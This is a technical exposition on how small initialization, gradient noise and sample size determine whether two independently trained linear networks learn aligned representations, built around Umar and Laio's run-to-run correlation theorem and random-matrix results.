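A small start leaves these frozen components close to zero, which is enough to determine the solution. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks*, a 2024 paper, uses the classical fact that, among all weight vectors that fit the data, only the minimum-norm solution is a combination of the training inputs. Any other solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every input, which adds length without changing any prediction on the training data. Suppose the only example is the input (2, 1) with label 2. The weights (0.8, 0.4) fit it and are a multiple of the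 input. The weights (1, 0) also fit, but they are longer and differ from the first pair by (0.2, −0.4), which is perpendicular to the input.

Marion and Chizat's convergence result also holds in this case, since only their description of the final singular values requires full coverage. Together with the frozen subspace, it implies that a network with one output ends near the minimum-norm solution, with a gap that goes to zero as the initial weights shrink. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) studies networks with one hidden layer and any number of outputs. It shows how the initialization can confine the weights, exactly or approximately, to a set where minimizing the error leads to the minimum-norm solution.

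The final product W2W1 contains a random coefficient for each unobserved direction. The standard deviation of this error is the final length of W2 times the standard deviation of the initial first-layer weights. At α = 0.5 and SNR = 5, with the same network and teacher as before, W2 ends with a length of about 3.4. Initial weights with standard deviation 0.001 therefore leave coefficients of about 0.003, compared with teacher weights of about 1.

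Reaching the shortest solution also depends on the network being fully connected. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) studies a family of linear architectures that includes convolutional and diagonal ones. For a class of these, gradient flow minimizes a quantity between a weighted ℓ2 norm (the ordinary length) and a weighted ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). In the example with one input, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), not (0.8, 0.4). Two networks of different designs may therefore reach different solutions from small starting weights, even on the same data.

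### Silent alignment

The growth equations imply that a network can find its direction long before its output changes noticeably. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) derive this separation in time exactly in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. Their network can have many outputs, and its target is the matrix C = yX/n, with one row per output. Let δ be the initial scale (they write ρ, which here stands for a cosine). Directions align with those of C in a time that doesn't depend on δ, while the loss remains at its initial value. The singular values grow later, largest first, at times proportional to log(1/δ). One of size σ becomes visible at about t = log(1/δ)/(2σ).

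We can apply their formulas to a network with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, with C of length 1. At the start, the learned direction is typically 45 degrees away from C, because the random hidden layer covers only half the input dimensions. The tangent of the angle falls as 1/cosh(t), so the angle is less than 6 degrees by t = 3. If δ is 10⁻⁸, the product W2W1 has by then reached only about a millionth of its final size, and the loss doesn't fall noticeably until about t = 9. Halving the initial weights, which divides δ by four, delays this fall by about 0.7 but leaves the alignment time unchanged.

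These results rest on two restrictive assumptions. The inputs must be whitened, meaning that the dataset varies equally in every direction, which is possible only when n is at least d. The output layer must also start at exactly zero, and the first layer must start with perpendicular rows of equal length in a random orientation. Umar and Laio's data are far from whitened, since at α = 2 the largest λ is about 34 times the smallest.

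Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to survive without whitening, because the terms that contain the input covariance are negligible while the weights are small, and they cite work that found a similar early phase in ReLU networks. With whitened inputs, C already has the direction of the final solution, but without whitening the network first aligns with C and has to turn later, as in the 39-degree example. Early alignment with the data therefore doesn't imply that two runs are already aligned with each other. The logarithmic delay is specific to two-layer networks, and in deeper networks the delay grows as a power of 1/δ.

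### Large starts and the lazy regime

With large initial weights, a network can fit the data while most of its weights stay near their starting values. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, training reshapes the hidden layer. Two lazy runs may compute the same function with unrelated hidden layers.

The exact solution by Martin and colleagues shows this for a single output. At the end of training, W1ᵀW1 consists of a learned part along C and a remainder in k − 1 directions set by the random start. The remainder has strength 2δ in each of these directions and never decays. It has no effect on the output, which matches the target exactly for any δ. With 100 hidden units and C of length 1, as before, the remainder accounts for about 2% of the average squared distance between hidden activities on new whitened inputs if δ is 10⁻⁴, and about 95% if δ is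 0.1. Two runs with δ = 0.1 would produce the same outputs, but the nearest neighbors in their hidden layers would depend mostly on the random starts.

With fewer examples than dimensions, a large start also affects the function, because the random coefficients in the unobserved directions are no longer negligible. The hidden layer is even more sensitive to the size of the start. A common initialization gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs. With 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 examples, the part of W1 that training leaves unchanged would then have a total squared size of 50, while the entire first layer of the small-start solution has a squared size of only about 12 at SNR = 5. An ordinary initialization is therefore too large to count as a small start, at least for a teacher with weights of this size.

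Marion and Chizat observed the transition in simulations with finite steps. They measured each solution's sharpness, the largest curvature of the error surface at that point. With enough data, all solutions compute the same function but differ in sharpness. After small starts, the final sharpness was close to the lowest possible value and didn't depend on the step size. Larger starts led to sharper solutions, up to a limit set by the step size. Training succeeded over a wide range of starting scales, so a low training error doesn't show that the start was small.

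Umar and Laio justify their assumption that W1 has rank one by comparing their formula with simulated networks. The close match supports the assumption for the starts they used, but it doesn't show that networks initialized in the ordinary way would behave similarly.

### Stopping early

The premise also requires training to finish, and in some directions this takes very long. Advani and Saxe give an explicit formula for a one-layer linear network. The error that label noise adds to the squared weight in direction i after time t is

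(σ_ε²/λᵢ)(1 − exp(−λᵢ t/τ))²

For a direction with λᵢ = 0.01, this is 0.9 times the noise variance at t = 10τ, 40 times at t = 100τ, and 100 times in the end. The directions that eventually absorb the most noise are also the slowest to learn. Training takes about τ/λ_min to finish, where λ_min is the smallest nonzero λ. In large dimensions this is about 6τ at α = 2 but 420τ at α = 1.1. In a two-layer network the factor u couples the directions and changes the speeds, but small λᵢ still slow down learning. A run near the interpolation threshold may therefore look finished while it is still far from the end point that the theory describes.

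Stopping early can make two runs agree more or less than full training would. Suppose that both stop just as the loss begins to fall, when each W1 points along its own c. For Gaussian inputs and a random teacher, the shared part of the two vectors c has an expected squared length of dσ_w²α², while each whole vector has dσ_w²(α² + α) + dσ_ε²α. In large dimensions, their cosine is therefore

α / (α + 1 + 1/SNR)

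At SNR = 5 and α = 1 this is 0.45, whereas Umar and Laio's formula gives zero for fully trained runs. At α = 2 it is 0.63, compared with 0.83 after full training. So the loss of alignment at the threshold comes from fitting the noise in the weakest directions late in training. Away from the threshold, stopping this early reduces alignment, because c still reflects the uneven spread of each dataset's inputs. Umar and Laio study only the end point of training and leave the dynamics to future work.

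### Selection by gradient noise

Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the steps keep fluctuating even where the average gradient is zero. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) argue that these fluctuations select a solution regardless of where training starts. The platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that large models converge on similar representations.

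They approximate SGD by adding a term to the training error: the step size times the average squared length of the gradient from a single example. When the step size is very small, the global minima of this modified error are the solutions that fit the data as well as possible and, among these, have the smallest single-example gradients. The networks in their theorem are linear, with fixed invertible matrices before and after the trained layers. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, provided that each is wide enough to represent the target rule. If both are at a global minimum, every layer of one has the same geometry as every layer of the other, up to an overall scale. The theorem doesn't prove that SGD reaches such a minimum.

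The proof uses a symmetry argument. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by g and dividing its outgoing weights by g leaves the output unchanged, but it divides the gradient for the incoming weights by g and multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by g. If the average squared lengths of these gradients were P and Q before the rescaling, their sum afterward is P/g² + Qg², which has a single minimum at g⁴ = P/Q. With P = 16 and Q = 1, the best g is 2, and the sum falls from 17 to 8. Ziyin and Chuang apply the same reasoning to mixtures of hidden units and get a balance condition between neighboring layers. Together with the fit to the data, this condition determines the representation up to a rotation.

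For two layers and one output, the added term is, apart from the size of the residual errors, the average of |x|²·|W2|² + |W1x|² over the training inputs. The minimum representation-norm solution of Braun and colleagues minimizes this term, up to a rescaling between the layers. With a single output, that solution has the same geometry on the training inputs as the solution that a small random start selects. For the linear teacher, we therefore expect the same result from both mechanisms when there are enough examples to cover every direction, and only tasks with several outputs could distinguish them.

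With fewer examples than dimensions, gradient noise can't select the solution in place of a small random start. Once a network fits its training data exactly, its errors are zero, so every single-example gradient is zero and the term added by the noise no longer favors one solution over another. The noise also can't act on unobserved directions, because no example has a component there.

Ziyin and Chuang list six ways for perfect alignment to fail:

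- Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, favors a different balance between the layers, which depends on how the inputs are presented.
- Plain gradient flow has no gradient noise, so the conserved difference between the layers preserves a trace of the start.
- Transforming the labels changes the solution, although transforming the inputs does not.
- A network may get stuck at a saddle point, where it has learned only part of the rule.
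- Each dataset may contain features that the other lacks.
- The aligned solution may be so sharply curved that steps of finite size can't settle there.

The objection to gradient flow doesn't contradict the small-start argument, because the conserved difference is negligible when the initial weights are negligible. The objection to weight decay also no longer applies when the network has one output, because the geometries then differ only in scale.

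The theorem's main limitation for separately sampled datasets is that its two networks train on transformed copies of the same examples, with the same labels and label noise. Network A trains on the pairs (Z_A xᵢ, yᵢ) and network B on (Z_B xᵢ, yᵢ), where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices. When the networks are compared, each also receives its own version of the test input. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with the same design. Two deep linear networks trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST digits, and every pair of layers became perfectly aligned. This is strong evidence that training can cancel an invertible change of the inputs. With fresh examples and fresh label noise, however, the best fit W2W1 differs between the two runs, and choosing among the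 solutions for one dataset can't remove that difference.

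## What the asymptotic analysis predicts for two runs

A run that starts from small random weights ends at the teacher plus an error caused by its own label noise, so the agreement between two runs depends on how large these errors are compared with the teacher. In their Theorem 1, Umar and Laio calculate this agreement for large n and d as the run-to-run correlation ρ*, the cosine between the input-side directions of two fully trained linear networks.

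### The theorem and its premises

The theorem and its proof use the following premises:

- Both runs train a linear network W2W1x with one output, by gradient descent from small random weights.
- One teacher w* generates all the labels. Its entries, the inputs and the label noise are independent Gaussian numbers with variances σ_w², 1/d and σ_ε².
- The two datasets are independent samples with the same number of examples and the same SNR.
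- The datasets nevertheless have the same input singular vectors V (the shared-basis assumption), so that only the eigenvalues λᵢ of XᵀX, the squared singular values, differ between them.
- Each first layer has the rank-one form W1 = r z Vᵀ, with its own r and z.
- Training continues until it reaches a global minimum of the training error.
- Both n and d grow without limit while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed.

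Under these premises,

ρ* = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))  for α > 1

ρ* = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α))  for α < 1

### From the trained solution to a ratio of sums

For run a, the end point derived earlier gives

zᵢᵃ = (wᵢ* + εᵢᵃ/√λᵢᵃ) / uᵃ

and run b has the same form with its own noise, eigenvalues and scale u. Because the two runs share V, the teacher's component wᵢ* is the same number in both.

Now multiply the two components and average over teachers and noise. The teacher's component times itself contributes σ_w². Every product that contains noise averages to zero, because the noise in one run is independent of the teacher and of the noise in the other run. The squared component within a single run averages σ_w² + σ_ε²/λᵢ, since there the noise does multiply itself. The scales uᵃ and uᵇ cancel in a cosine, which leaves

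ρ* = Σ σ_w² / √[ Σ(σ_w² + σ_ε²/λᵢᵃ) · Σ(σ_w² + σ_ε²/λᵢᵇ) ]

where the sums run over the directions with nonzero eigenvalues.

Strictly, this is a ratio of averages, not the average cosine. The difference disappears in high dimensions, at least away from α = 1, because each sum has many terms and stays close to its average. By a rough calculation, the cosines for individual pairs of runs with d = 200, α = 2 and SNR = 5 would still scatter by about 0.02 around the predicted 0.83.

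### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The only unknown left is the average of 1/λ. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how unevenly a finite sample spreads over the input directions. As n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the histogram of the eigenvalues of XᵀX settles into the density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ)

between the edges λ₋ = (1 − √α)² and λ₊ = (1 + √α)². For α < 1, a share 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, one for each direction that the data leave uncovered. At α = 2 the eigenvalues range from 0.17 to 5.83, although their average is 2.

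The average of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues is 1/(α − 1) above the interpolation threshold and 1/(1 − α) below it. Above the threshold, substituting this average into the ratio of sums gives the theorem's formula directly.

Below the threshold, the ratio as Umar and Laio print it leads to SNR/(SNR + 1/(1 − α)), without the factor α in the theorem. The sum in the numerator and both sums in the denominator have αd terms, so the number of terms cancels. The factor appears if the two datasets cover different directions. Each covers αd of the d directions, and if the two selections are independent, they share only about α²d directions, which are the only ones that contribute to the numerator. This count is right for random inputs because, as Nakkiran notes, projecting a fixed vector onto the span of n Gaussian inputs gives, on average, α times the vector. The published formula is therefore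 appropriate for separately sampled data, but below the threshold it needs an assumption about coverage that the printed derivation omits. The factor makes a large difference when there is little data. At α = 0.1 and SNR = 5, the correlation is 0.08 with the factor and 0.82 without it.

The eigenvalue law does not require Gaussian inputs. In *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, Yaskov (2015) proves it for any independent entries with mean zero and equal variance, provided extreme values are rare enough, and for some inputs with dependent entries. However, the law describes only the histogram of eigenvalues, and a handful of eigenvalues very close to zero would dominate the average of 1/λ without changing the histogram.

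Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, provide a result that closes this gap away from α = 1. They study the minimum-norm solution of linear regression for inputs with independent entries and slightly more than four finite moments. In the present notation, its squared length divided by d tends to

σ_w² + σ_ε²/(α − 1)  for α > 1

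α (σ_w² + σ_ε²/(1 − α))  for α < 1

These are the sums in the denominator of Umar and Laio's ratio. They are obtained from one dataset, so they require no assumption about a second. The only property of the teacher that affects the limit is its length. With Gaussian inputs, which have no preferred direction, a teacher that uses a single input should therefore produce the same agreement between runs as an equally long one that uses all 200.

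### Why agreement collapses at the threshold

Nakkiran also derives the average of 1/λ below the threshold by adding one example at a time, which makes the cause of the collapse easier to see. Let F be the sum of all the 1/λ, divided by d. The noise then contributes dσ_ε²F to the squared length of W2W1.

Suppose that the network fits n examples exactly and we add another. Its error on the new label has two noisy parts: the noise in that label, with variance σ_ε², and the effect of all the noise it has already fitted, with variance σ_ε²F. The network has to remove this error without disturbing its fit to the earlier examples. It can use only the part of the new input that lies outside their span, whose expected squared length is 1 − α. The correction therefore adds σ_ε²(1 + F)/(1 − α) to the squared length of the noise. In the limit of large d this becomes

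dF/dα = (1 + F)/(1 − α)

with the solution F = α/(1 − α).

The growth accelerates because noise that the network has already fitted enlarges the next error, while the part of the input available for correcting it shrinks. With d = 200, the 181st example adds about 81 times as much squared noise as the 21st. The teacher's contribution grows by only σ_w² with each example, because each example uncovers one more direction. Above the threshold, the network can no longer fit every example exactly, so further examples average the noise out.

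At α = 1 the lower edge of the eigenvalue density reaches zero. Near zero the density is about 1/(π√λ), so about 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01. In those directions the noise variance in the solution is more than 100 times the noise variance in the labels. The average of 1/λ is infinite, so the formula gives ρ* = 0 for any finite SNR.

For a dataset of finite size we can also ask how weak its weakest direction is. Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, state the law that Edelman derived for square Gaussian matrices. With inputs of variance 1/d, the probability that d²λ_min is at most t tends to

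1 − exp(−t/2 − √t)

This gives a median λ_min of about 0.3/d², or 0.000007 for d = 200. At SNR = 5, with teacher weights of standard deviation 1, the noise in the corresponding direction has a standard deviation of about 160, while the entire teacher has a length of about 14. The trained network therefore responds almost entirely to its dataset's weakest direction, and its own label noise determines the strength and sign of that response. The two runs have only the teacher in common, and it contributes less than 1% of the squared length of such a solution.

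Tao and Vu prove that the same limit holds when the entries come from other distributions with enough finite moments, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability. The collapse at the threshold therefore also occurs for these non-Gaussian inputs.

The asymptotic formula is accurate even a short distance from the threshold. For Gaussian inputs with n > d + 1, the exact average of 1/λ is d/(n − d − 1). With d = 200 and n = 220, this is 10.5, compared with 10 in the limit. Using the exact value lowers the predicted correlation from 0.33 to 0.32.

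### The shape of the curve

These values are calculations from the formulas above at SNR = 5. The last column gives the conditional copula entropy (CCE).

| α | Examples if d = 200 | Smallest nonzero λ | Average 1/λ | ρ* | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 0.08 | < 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.086 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| 0.71 | 142 | 0.025 | 3.4 | 0.42 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 0.003 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
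| 1 | 200 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 0.051 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The noise per covered direction is the same at α = 0.5 and α = 1.5, but the correlation is half as large at α = 0.5. The factor α causes the whole difference, because at α = 0.5 each run's data cover only half the input directions, and the other run's data cover only half of those.

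The remaining results in this part are also calculations from the formula. Above the threshold, SNR and sample size affect the correlation ρ* only through the product s = SNR·(α − 1), with ρ* = s/(1 + s). Halving the noise variance therefore has the same effect as doubling n − d, the number of examples beyond the threshold. The correlation reaches one half at α = 1 + 1/SNR, which is 1.2 at SNR = 5 and 1.01 at SNR = 100. With clean labels, the gap on this side of the threshold is so narrow that an experiment with widely spaced sample sizes could miss it.

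Below the threshold, more data increases the overlap between the directions that the two runs cover, but it also increases the noise in those directions. To find the best compromise, write b = 1 − α, so that

ρ* = SNR·b(1 − b) / (1 + SNR·b)

The derivative with respect to b is zero when SNR·b² + 2b − 1 = 0. The positive solution is b = 1/(1 + √(1 + SNR)), so the peak is at

α = 1 − 1/(1 + √(1 + SNR))

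and its height is

(√(1 + SNR) − 1) / (√(1 + SNR) + 1)

At SNR = 1, the correlation peaks at 0.17, near α = 0.59. The peak rises to 0.42, near α = 0.71, at SNR = 5 and to 0.82, near α = 0.91, at SNR = 100. As the labels become extremely noisy, the peak moves toward α = ½ and its height approaches zero.

Beyond the peak, more data makes the two runs less alike until α passes the threshold at 1. The correlation then rises, and it regains its peak value half as far above α = 1 as the peak is below it. For d = 200 and SNR = 5, two runs with 142 examples each agree as well as two runs with 229 each, and any number in between gives weaker agreement.

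The correlation also vanishes as α goes to zero, where it is approximately α·SNR/(SNR + 1). This happens mainly because the two runs learn about different directions in input space. With 10 examples in 200 dimensions, each run learns about a 10-dimensional subspace, and two random subspaces of that size are almost perpendicular. Noise is not the main cause, because the average of 1/λ is close to one, and cleaner labels can't raise the correlation above α.

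### How many examples a chosen agreement requires

Solving the formula for the sample size, again as a calculation, gives

n = d (1 + ρ*/((1 − ρ*)·SNR))

for runs above the threshold. Suppose that we want a correlation of 0.95 with d = 200 and SNR = 5. Then ρ*/(1 − ρ*) is 19, and dividing by the SNR gives 3.8, so each run needs 200 × 4.8 = 960 examples. At SNR = 1 each would need 4,000. The last few percent are expensive: raising the target from 0.95 to 0.99 at SNR = 5 increases the requirement from 960 to 4,160.

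With fewer examples than dimensions, the two runs can reach an alignment of 0.95 only if the labels are very clean, with an SNR of at least 1,520.

The theorem is for two runs with the same sample size, but its derivation also covers unequal sizes. The correlation is then the geometric mean of the correlations for two equal-sized pairs, one at each sample size. A run with 400 examples and another with 1,000 should have a correlation of √(0.83 × 0.95), or about 0.89.

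### The simulation check

Umar and Laio compare the formula with simulated networks that have 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. They train pairs of networks to convergence on independent datasets, measure the CCE on 10,000 test inputs and average it over 50 repetitions. They take the comparison as validating both the shared-basis assumption and the rank-one form. The CCE rises with the SNR. At α = 1 it is approximately zero for every SNR they tried, and it rises again with more data.

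This test is demanding above the threshold, because the predicted CCE is large and changes quickly with α, but much weaker below the threshold unless the SNR is high. At SNR = 5, the predicted CCE below the threshold never exceeds 0.009, and the histogram method inflates the estimate by about 0.005, so the simulation can hardly confirm where the peak lies. It can still rule out the version of the formula without the factor α, which would give a CCE of 0.22 at α = 0.1, where the published formula gives practically zero.

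### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 describes only the end of training. A one-layer linear network needs time τ/λ_min to get there, which would typically be more than 100,000τ when d = n = 200.

The theorem also assumes no regularization, and a suitable penalty removes the collapse. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of W2W1, which multiplies the component along each singular vector by λ/(λ + c), where c is the strength of the penalty. Advani and Saxe give c = 1/SNR as the best choice for predicting new labels. For independently sampled datasets, we calculate that the run-to-run correlation with this choice is the average of λ/(λ + 1/SNR) over the Marchenko–Pastur law, including the zero eigenvalues. At SNR = 5, the correlation rises steadily with the amount of data, from 0.38 at α = 0.5 to 0.64 at the threshold and 0.85 at α = 2.

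Real inputs are usually correlated, whereas the theorem's inputs vary equally in every direction. Hastie and colleagues show that above the threshold, the error caused by noise doesn't depend on the input covariance. The correlation between two runs' outputs on new inputs should therefore follow the same formula there, with SNR redefined as the teacher's contribution to the label variance divided by the noise variance. Below the threshold, the result depends on whether the teacher lies along directions in which the inputs vary a lot or a little, so no single curve covers all cases.

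Width doesn't appear in the formula because r has length one for any number of hidden units. Depth doesn't affect the end point either if the network is linear and has one output. In Advani and Saxe's reduced equations, extra layers change only a scalar that sets the speed of learning. But Advani and Saxe warn that several outputs may make an important difference.

Umar and Laio leave a nonlinear version of the theorem to future work and suggest that it might reveal effects of width and depth that the linear case can't show.

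## Do the two datasets have to share input singular vectors?

The two datasets don't have to share input singular vectors. The assumption that they do is false for the inputs in Theorem 1, but the formula for ρ* is still correct. Umar and Laio note that other analyses of linear networks commonly make this assumption, and they treat the match between formula and simulation as a validation. But the networks in their simulations train on independently drawn inputs, which don't share singular vectors either, so the match is evidence that the formula works without the assumption.

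Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction have the same distribution after any rotation of the input space. Rotating a dataset also rotates its singular vectors, so every orientation of those vectors is equally likely. The singular vectors of the two datasets, V_a and V_b, therefore point in uniformly random directions, independently of each other.

The squared cosines between one singular vector of the first dataset and all d singular vectors of the second add up to one, because the d vectors are a complete set of perpendicular axes. By symmetry, each squared cosine has the same average, 1/d. With d = 200 this is 0.005, so the overlap is small, with a typical cosine of about 0.07. Neither collecting more data nor pairing the vectors by eigenvalue increases the overlap. *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) derives the same average of 1/d for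 vectors with equal eigenvalues when the inputs have no preferred direction.

### The formula without a shared basis

The following calculation recovers ρ* from the minimum-norm solution alone. Let w_a be the row W2W1 at the end of run a. The labels of that run are y_a = X_a w* + ε_a, where ε_a now stands for the list of all n noise terms. The pseudoinverse X_a⁺ is the matrix that turns a list of labels into the shortest weight vector that fits them as well as possible. It has the same singular vectors as X_a, with the reciprocals of the nonzero singular values. Applying it to the labels gives

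w_a = P_a w* + X_a⁺ε_a

where P_a = X_a⁺X_a is the projection onto the span of the inputs. It keeps the part of w* that lies in directions the data cover and removes the rest.

Multiplying out w_a·w_b gives four terms. The three that contain label noise average to zero, as before, so only (P_a w*)·(P_b w*) remains. The entries of w* are independent with variance σ_w², so its average is

E[w_a·w_b] = σ_w² E[tr(P_aP_b)]

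where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared length of one solution has a teacher part and a noise part:

E|w_a|² = σ_w² E[tr P_a] + σ_ε² E[Σ 1/λᵢ]

The trace of P_a is the number of directions that the data cover, and the last sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues.

Above the interpolation threshold, each dataset covers every direction. Both projections are then the identity matrix I, and tr(P_aP_b) = d. The sum of the 1/λᵢ is d/(α − 1), so

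ρ* = dσ_w² / (dσ_w² + dσ_ε²/(α − 1)) = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

This is the formula in the theorem. The singular vectors no longer appear because a projection onto the whole space is the same matrix in any basis. With d = 200, α = 2, σ_w² = 1 and σ_ε² = 0.2, the dot product averages 200 and the squared length averages 240, so their ratio is 0.83.

Below the threshold, P_a covers a random n-dimensional subspace. The inputs favor no direction, so the average of P_a over datasets must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is n, which makes the average αI. The two datasets are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

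E[tr(P_aP_b)] = tr(αI · αI) = α²d

The squared length is αd(σ_w² + σ_ε²/(1 − α)), since there are αd nonzero eigenvalues and 1/λ averages 1/(1 − α) over them. Therefore

ρ* = α²dσ_w² / [αd(σ_w² + σ_ε²/(1 − α))] = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α))

which again agrees with the theorem. At α = 0.5, with the other values unchanged, the dot product averages 50 and the squared length 140, so ρ* is 0.36.

The factor α is thus the share of one run's covered directions that the other run's data also cover. This is true of individual directions as well as on average. *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (Lin and Pan, 2024) considers uᵀDu, where u is a singular vector of one dataset and D is a fixed matrix. It proves that this number approaches a predictable limit for each singular vector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and gives the rate. If D is the projection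 P_b from an independent dataset and the inputs are isotropic (equally variable in every direction), the limit is α.

### Comparison with the published sum

Umar and Laio derive the formula from z_a and z_b, the coordinates of the two input-side directions along the singular vectors. The dot product of the coordinates equals the dot product of the directions only if the two datasets share a basis. With independent bases, the teacher's coordinates along V_a and V_b are unrelated, so their correlation is close to zero even if both runs have learned the teacher perfectly. The theorem describes the correlation between z_a and z_b, which is correct only if the basis is shared. For independent inputs, the formula instead gives the cosine between the directions m_a = z_aV_aᵀ and m_b = z_bV_bᵀ. These directions determine which test inputs are neighbors in the hidden layer, so the prediction for the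 conditional copula entropy (CCE) is unaffected.

Below the threshold, as noted earlier, the published sum gives SNR/(SNR + 1/(1 − α)), without the factor α, because it counts the same αd covered directions for both runs. At α = 0.5 and SNR = 5, the correlation depends on the coverage as follows:

| Inputs of the two runs | Average of tr(P_aP_b) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same singular vectors, same directions uncovered | αd | 0.71 |
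| Same singular vectors, uncovered directions chosen independently | α²d | 0.36 |
| Independent Gaussian inputs | α²d | 0.36 |

The theorem's premises don't specify which eigenvalues are zero in each dataset, so they allow both of the first two cases. The published formula therefore requires independent coverage but not shared singular vectors.

The first case also describes a feasible experiment in which two runs share inputs but the second uses newly measured labels. Below the threshold, sharing inputs makes the runs agree much more closely. Above the threshold, it makes no difference to the formula, because both projections are then the identity matrix. With 400 examples in 200 dimensions, the correlation is 0.83 whether the inputs are shared or separate.

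Below the threshold, partial reuse gives an intermediate result. Suppose each run has 100 inputs in 200 dimensions, the two runs share 50 of those inputs, and all labels are measured separately. The shared inputs span 50 directions that both runs cover, which contribute 50 to the trace. In the remaining 150 dimensions, each run covers a random 50-dimensional subspace, and the overlap between the two subspaces contributes 50 × 50/150, or about 17. The total is about 67, compared with 50 for separate inputs and 100 for identical ones, and the correlation is 0.48.

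The inputs don't have to be isotropic either, as long as the data cover every direction. Bun and colleagues' review gives a general rule for the sum of 1/λᵢ: the trace of the inverse sample covariance is larger than the trace of the inverse true covariance by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n). If h is the average of the reciprocals of the true input variances, scaled so that the variances themselves average one, the cosine between the two weight vectors becomes

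SNR / (SNR + h/(α − 1))

Suppose half the directions have variance 1.8 and half have variance 0.2. Then h is 2.78, and at α = 2 and SNR = 5 the cosine falls from 0.83 to 0.64. The two networks' outputs on new inputs still have a correlation of 0.83, because the weight errors are largest in the directions where the inputs vary least. Neither calculation assumes that the two datasets share singular vectors.

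### Tasks that depend on the singular vectors

A linear autoencoder is trained to reproduce its inputs. Its hidden layer has k units, fewer than the d input dimensions, so W2W1 has rank at most k and can't reproduce every possible input. The error is smallest when W2W1 is the projection onto the k leading input singular vectors, the directions in which the training inputs vary most. A linear denoiser, which recovers clean inputs from noisy ones, also depends on these vectors.

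With isotropic inputs, two such autoencoders learn unrelated directions. At d = 200 and k = 1, the squared cosine between them averages 1/200. At k = 20, each direction that one run keeps has on average a tenth of its squared length inside the other run's 20-dimensional subspace, which is the chance level k/d. Even a million examples would not align the two runs, because the distribution has no leading directions and random variation in each sample determines which directions the run learns. In the regression task, by contrast, the labels identify one direction in input space, and every additional example beyond the threshold improves the estimate of that direction.

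A network with several outputs learns a matrix instead of a single row, so its first layer depends on the singular vectors of the input-output map W2W1, which differ from those of the inputs. For a minimum weight-norm solution with enough hidden units, W1ᵀW1 is the matrix square root of (W2W1)ᵀ(W2W1). So if two runs learn nearly the same map, their first layers are nearly the same up to a rotation of the hidden units, regardless of the singular vectors of X_a and X_b.

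Problems arise when the network has too few hidden units to represent the whole map. Suppose two runs with two inputs and two outputs learn these maps, which differ only in the sign of a small error:

run a: [3, 0.1; 0.1, 2.9]  run b: [3, −0.1; −0.1, 2.9]

The first singular vectors of the two maps are 63 degrees apart, because the singular values differ by only 0.1 and an error of 0.1 is enough to rotate the vectors that far. With two hidden units, this doesn't matter, because W1ᵀW1 equals the map itself in this example and the entry-by-entry cosine between the two versions is 0.998. With one hidden unit and inputs that vary equally in both directions, each run keeps only its first singular vector, so the two first layers respond to directions 63 degrees apart.

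With early stopping, the input singular vectors matter even in the single-output regression task. Learning is slower along singular vectors with small eigenvalues, so a partly trained network has learned less of the teacher in those directions. The resulting distortion depends on the singular vectors of the network's own dataset and disappears only when training finishes.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for runs that stop just as the loss begins to fall, when each W1 points along c = yX. For separate isotropic datasets the cosine at that point is α/(α + 1 + 1/SNR), as calculated earlier. For two runs with the same inputs and fresh label noise it is

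(α + 1) / (α + 1 + 1/SNR)

At α = 2 and SNR = 5, the early cosine is 0.63 with separate inputs and 0.94 with common inputs. At the end of training, the cosine is 0.83 for both pairs of runs.

Unequal input variances can have a similar effect to sharing the inputs, because all datasets from the distribution then share some leading directions. Suppose one of 200 input directions has 100 times the variance of each of the others, every component of the teacher has size 1, and the noise variance is again 0.2. With 400 separate examples per run, the cosine is about 0.97 early in training, because both runs have mainly learned the teacher's component along the strong direction. Further training adds the weaker components along with their noise, and the cosine falls to 0.83. With isotropic inputs, the cosine rises to the same value during training.

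### How strong a direction must be

An autoencoder or a partly trained network can agree with a second run only if the leading singular vectors reflect the distribution. Bun and colleagues' review gives the exact condition for one strong direction. Let the inputs have variance 1 + θ along that direction and variance 1 along all the others, apart from a common scale, and let γ = d/n, the reciprocal of the sample ratio. In large dimensions, the squared cosine between the leading singular vector of a sample and the true strong direction is

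(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)  if θ > √γ

and zero otherwise.

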